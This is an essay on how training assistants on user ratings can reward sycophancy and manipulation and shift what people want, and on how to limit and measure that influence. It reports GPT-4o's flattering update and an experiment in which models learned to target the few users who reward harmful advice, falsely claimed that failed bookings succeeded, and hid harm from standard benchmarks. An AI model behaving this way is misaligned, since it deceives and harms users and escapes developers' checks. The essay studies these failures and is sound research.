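A ChatGPT update shows what can happen when a developer trains a model on users' immediate reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes to memory and newer data, weakened the main reward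 signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no figures that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test of the new model with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before launches and to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

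A fairer voting rule would probably not have helped, since the users in the test liked the model. The fault was in the ratings, which measured how people felt right after an answer. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when people tire of flattery, but not when an assistant changes what satisfies them, because the user in the five-day example is most satisfied at the end of a week of clickbait.

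The episode is evidence that ratings can reward bad behaviour, but not that ChatGPT changed what its users want. A few days would hardly have been long enough to detect such a change.

### Training against simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined how far training on user ratings can go wrong. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then collected new ones and repeated the process. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, uses individual ratings instead of comparisons between two answers.

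They tried four settings, and harmful behaviour emerged in all of them within a few rounds:

- In therapy conversations, the model encouraged violence, theft or drug use when the user wanted approval for it.
- When a booking tool failed, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model left out the risks. Users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation.
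- On political questions, the model agreed strongly with whatever the user believed.

The smoking case comes closest to induced preference shift, since the model raised its ratings by changing what the user did and felt, though the team acknowledges that the case is unrealistic. The therapy and political conversations lasted only one exchange, so a short horizon didn't prevent the harm in those cases.

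In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character in the conversation and gave almost everyone else appropriate answers. An average over all users would hardly reveal the harmful answers. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored about the same as before training.

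Personal weights and user features help a system serve a minority, but they can also help it find the people whose approval is easiest to win by harmful means. Any method that gives different people different answers carries this risk. Using paid labellers is safer because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most labellers share.

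Two remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

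The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and no real users took part. The results show that training can produce targeted manipulation if a few users reward it. It is still unknown how many real users would reward manipulation, or for what purposes.

### Do assistants change people's minds?

Experiments with real people have mostly tested chatbots that researchers told to persuade them. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on studies in *Science* and *Nature* in which short conversations moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved up to ten points. A month later, about half the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

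Influence during ordinary use seems to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

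| Condition | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

This is reassuring about politics, because users can avoid a conversation that openly tries to convert them. But Kalla tested one policy issue, and a chatbot that raises it only when the subject comes up naturally may have few chances to argue. Trained systems might also have more influence over what people want from them, which is what developers measure.

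Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a preference of that kind in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

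Most of this gap came from people who warmed to strangers after meeting one, rather than from the effect of the AI. Judging by the group sizes, about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had wanted an AI beforehand, as had about 62% of those assigned to a person. Talking to the AI raised support for it by only about two points overall, while talking to a person lowered it by about 17. Even so, people who had first asked for a human chose the AI more often if they had talked to it, and they found it more supportive than they had expected.

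The same paper reports a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial and notes that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes covered in a separate report. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but participants chose how much to use it, so unhappy people may have used it more.

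Two other studies offer relevant but inconclusive evidence. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every experimental group felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves with each session. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people talked to a version of GPT-4o, which treated the actions of half of them as justified and those of the other half as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The researchers concluded what the title states, but the comparison model was harsh rather than neutral, so part of the difference between the groups may come from people's reaction to criticism.

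The experiments show that assistants can shift people's opinions in a single conversation and, within a month, their willingness to use assistants. None tested whether a system that adapts to its users changes them in ways that raise its own score. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that such trials are limited because they are short and because people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations.

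### Consent and user control

One answer is to let people decide how a system may influence them. This works well when someone asks for a specific change, such as help to stop smoking, and can tell whether it is happening. General warnings seem much less effective. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes an experiment in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from an AI that researchers had set up to favour one side. The writers' views moved towards the AI's position whether or not the researchers had warned them about its bias. People can therefore agree to use a biased system and still be unable to resist its bias.

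Consent also raises the question of which version of the person should give it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Obeying the first request overrules what Alice wants now, while obeying the second makes the first worthless and would give an assistant trained on her satisfaction an incentive to wear down her resolve. A sensible compromise might be to let Alice choose a delay in advance, so that if she cancels the rule, the change takes effect the next day.

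User control has a similar weakness, because people set controls according to their current preferences. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised more ways to customize ChatGPT, including a choice of default personalities. Customization respects differences between people and makes one company's default less important. But on the third day of the example, a user who can choose freely will choose clickbait. The developer could instead ask people what they want from a feed before it starts adapting to them, then show them their answer months later beside a summary of what they have been watching. Users could then compare the two themselves, though they may well prefer the new habit.

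### Acceptable and unacceptable influence

Avoiding influence altogether is neither possible nor desirable. A tutor who leaves a pupil's interests unchanged has probably failed, and people go to therapy to change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Clickbait and Spanish lessons can have identical numbers in the model, so a developer needs information from outside it to tell good influence from bad.

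For this purpose, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose in *Constructive Alignment* that a system should improve people's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, within five limits. They assume that people have several layers of preference, from momentary urges to goals, identity and values, that these layers change, and that people form them partly through interaction, including with AI. The verdicts in the table are one way to apply the five limits to the example.

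| Limit | Clickbait | Spanish lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence: the layers of preference shouldn't work against each other | Fails if the user wants to be well informed | Pass |
| Reflective endorsement: the person approves when looking back | Passes, because the changed user likes it | Pass |
| Bounded influence: preferences stay close to a baseline | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline |
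| Epistemic integrity: factual errors that shape preferences don't increase | Fails if the stories mislead | Pass |
| Empowerment: when the system is unsure what people want, it keeps their options open | Probably fails if it narrows their interests | Probably pass |

Reflective endorsement relies on final preferences, so it has the same weakness as the third row of the five-day table. The limits on coherence and factual error separate the two cases better because they depend on how the change came about and what else the person cares about.

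For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance Δ(t) between a person's expected preferences at time t with the system and under a baseline. They require

sum of Δ(t) over the period ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

If we represent the user's preferences by the value they put on clickbait, the distance is 0.8 on each of the last four days, for a total of 3.2. A budget B of 2 would therefore forbid the clickbait. The baseline can depend on the purpose. For Spanish lessons, it could be what a human tutor would achieve, and the lessons would then use little or none of the budget.

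The formulas need more work. The first limit counts a lasting change again at every step, so even a tiny change will eventually exceed the budget. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how fast preferences change, but as written it controls how far they may move from the baseline. Because the distance compares averages, a developer who applied it to a whole population would miss a system that made half its users more extreme in one direction and half in the other.

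They present the proposal as a starting point, without experiments, and leave others to choose the distances, budgets and baselines. They concede that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when people's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. Their objection that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing is fair, but budgets replace that problem with another, since someone has to decide how much influence is too much. Their suggestion of stricter limits for systems that are personal, persistent and powerful seems reasonable, because a companion that someone talks to every night needs an influence budget and a spelling checker hardly does.

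### Measuring the system's own effect

None of these limits can work unless the developer knows what the system is doing to people. The most direct way to find out is to keep a random group of users on a version that doesn't adapt, ask both groups the same questions every few months, and compare their answers. Values that change because of outside events should change in both groups, so a growing gap between them is evidence of the system's influence. The groups have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as Kalla's 0.034 standard deviations, the developer needs about

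2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.034² ≈ 13,600 people in each group

Using each person's earlier answers to reduce noise would lower the number of people needed. That number is a small share of a large platform's users, but most smaller developers will be able to detect only bigger shifts. The comparison will also understate the effect if people in the two groups influence each other.

When a gap appears, the developer should ask people in both groups for their reasons before correcting it. Users of the adaptive version may have learned something useful, as people did when they found that an AI was more supportive than they had assumed. If they can't give a reason they stand by, or if their reason rests on a false belief, the next round of training should take its comparisons on that subject from the group with the non-adaptive version. The jury method makes this fairly easy, because the developer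 recruits the jurors and can choose people who have had little contact with the system. A method that learns from whoever is using the product, like the neural urn method, doesn't keep such a group separate unless the developer builds that in from the start.
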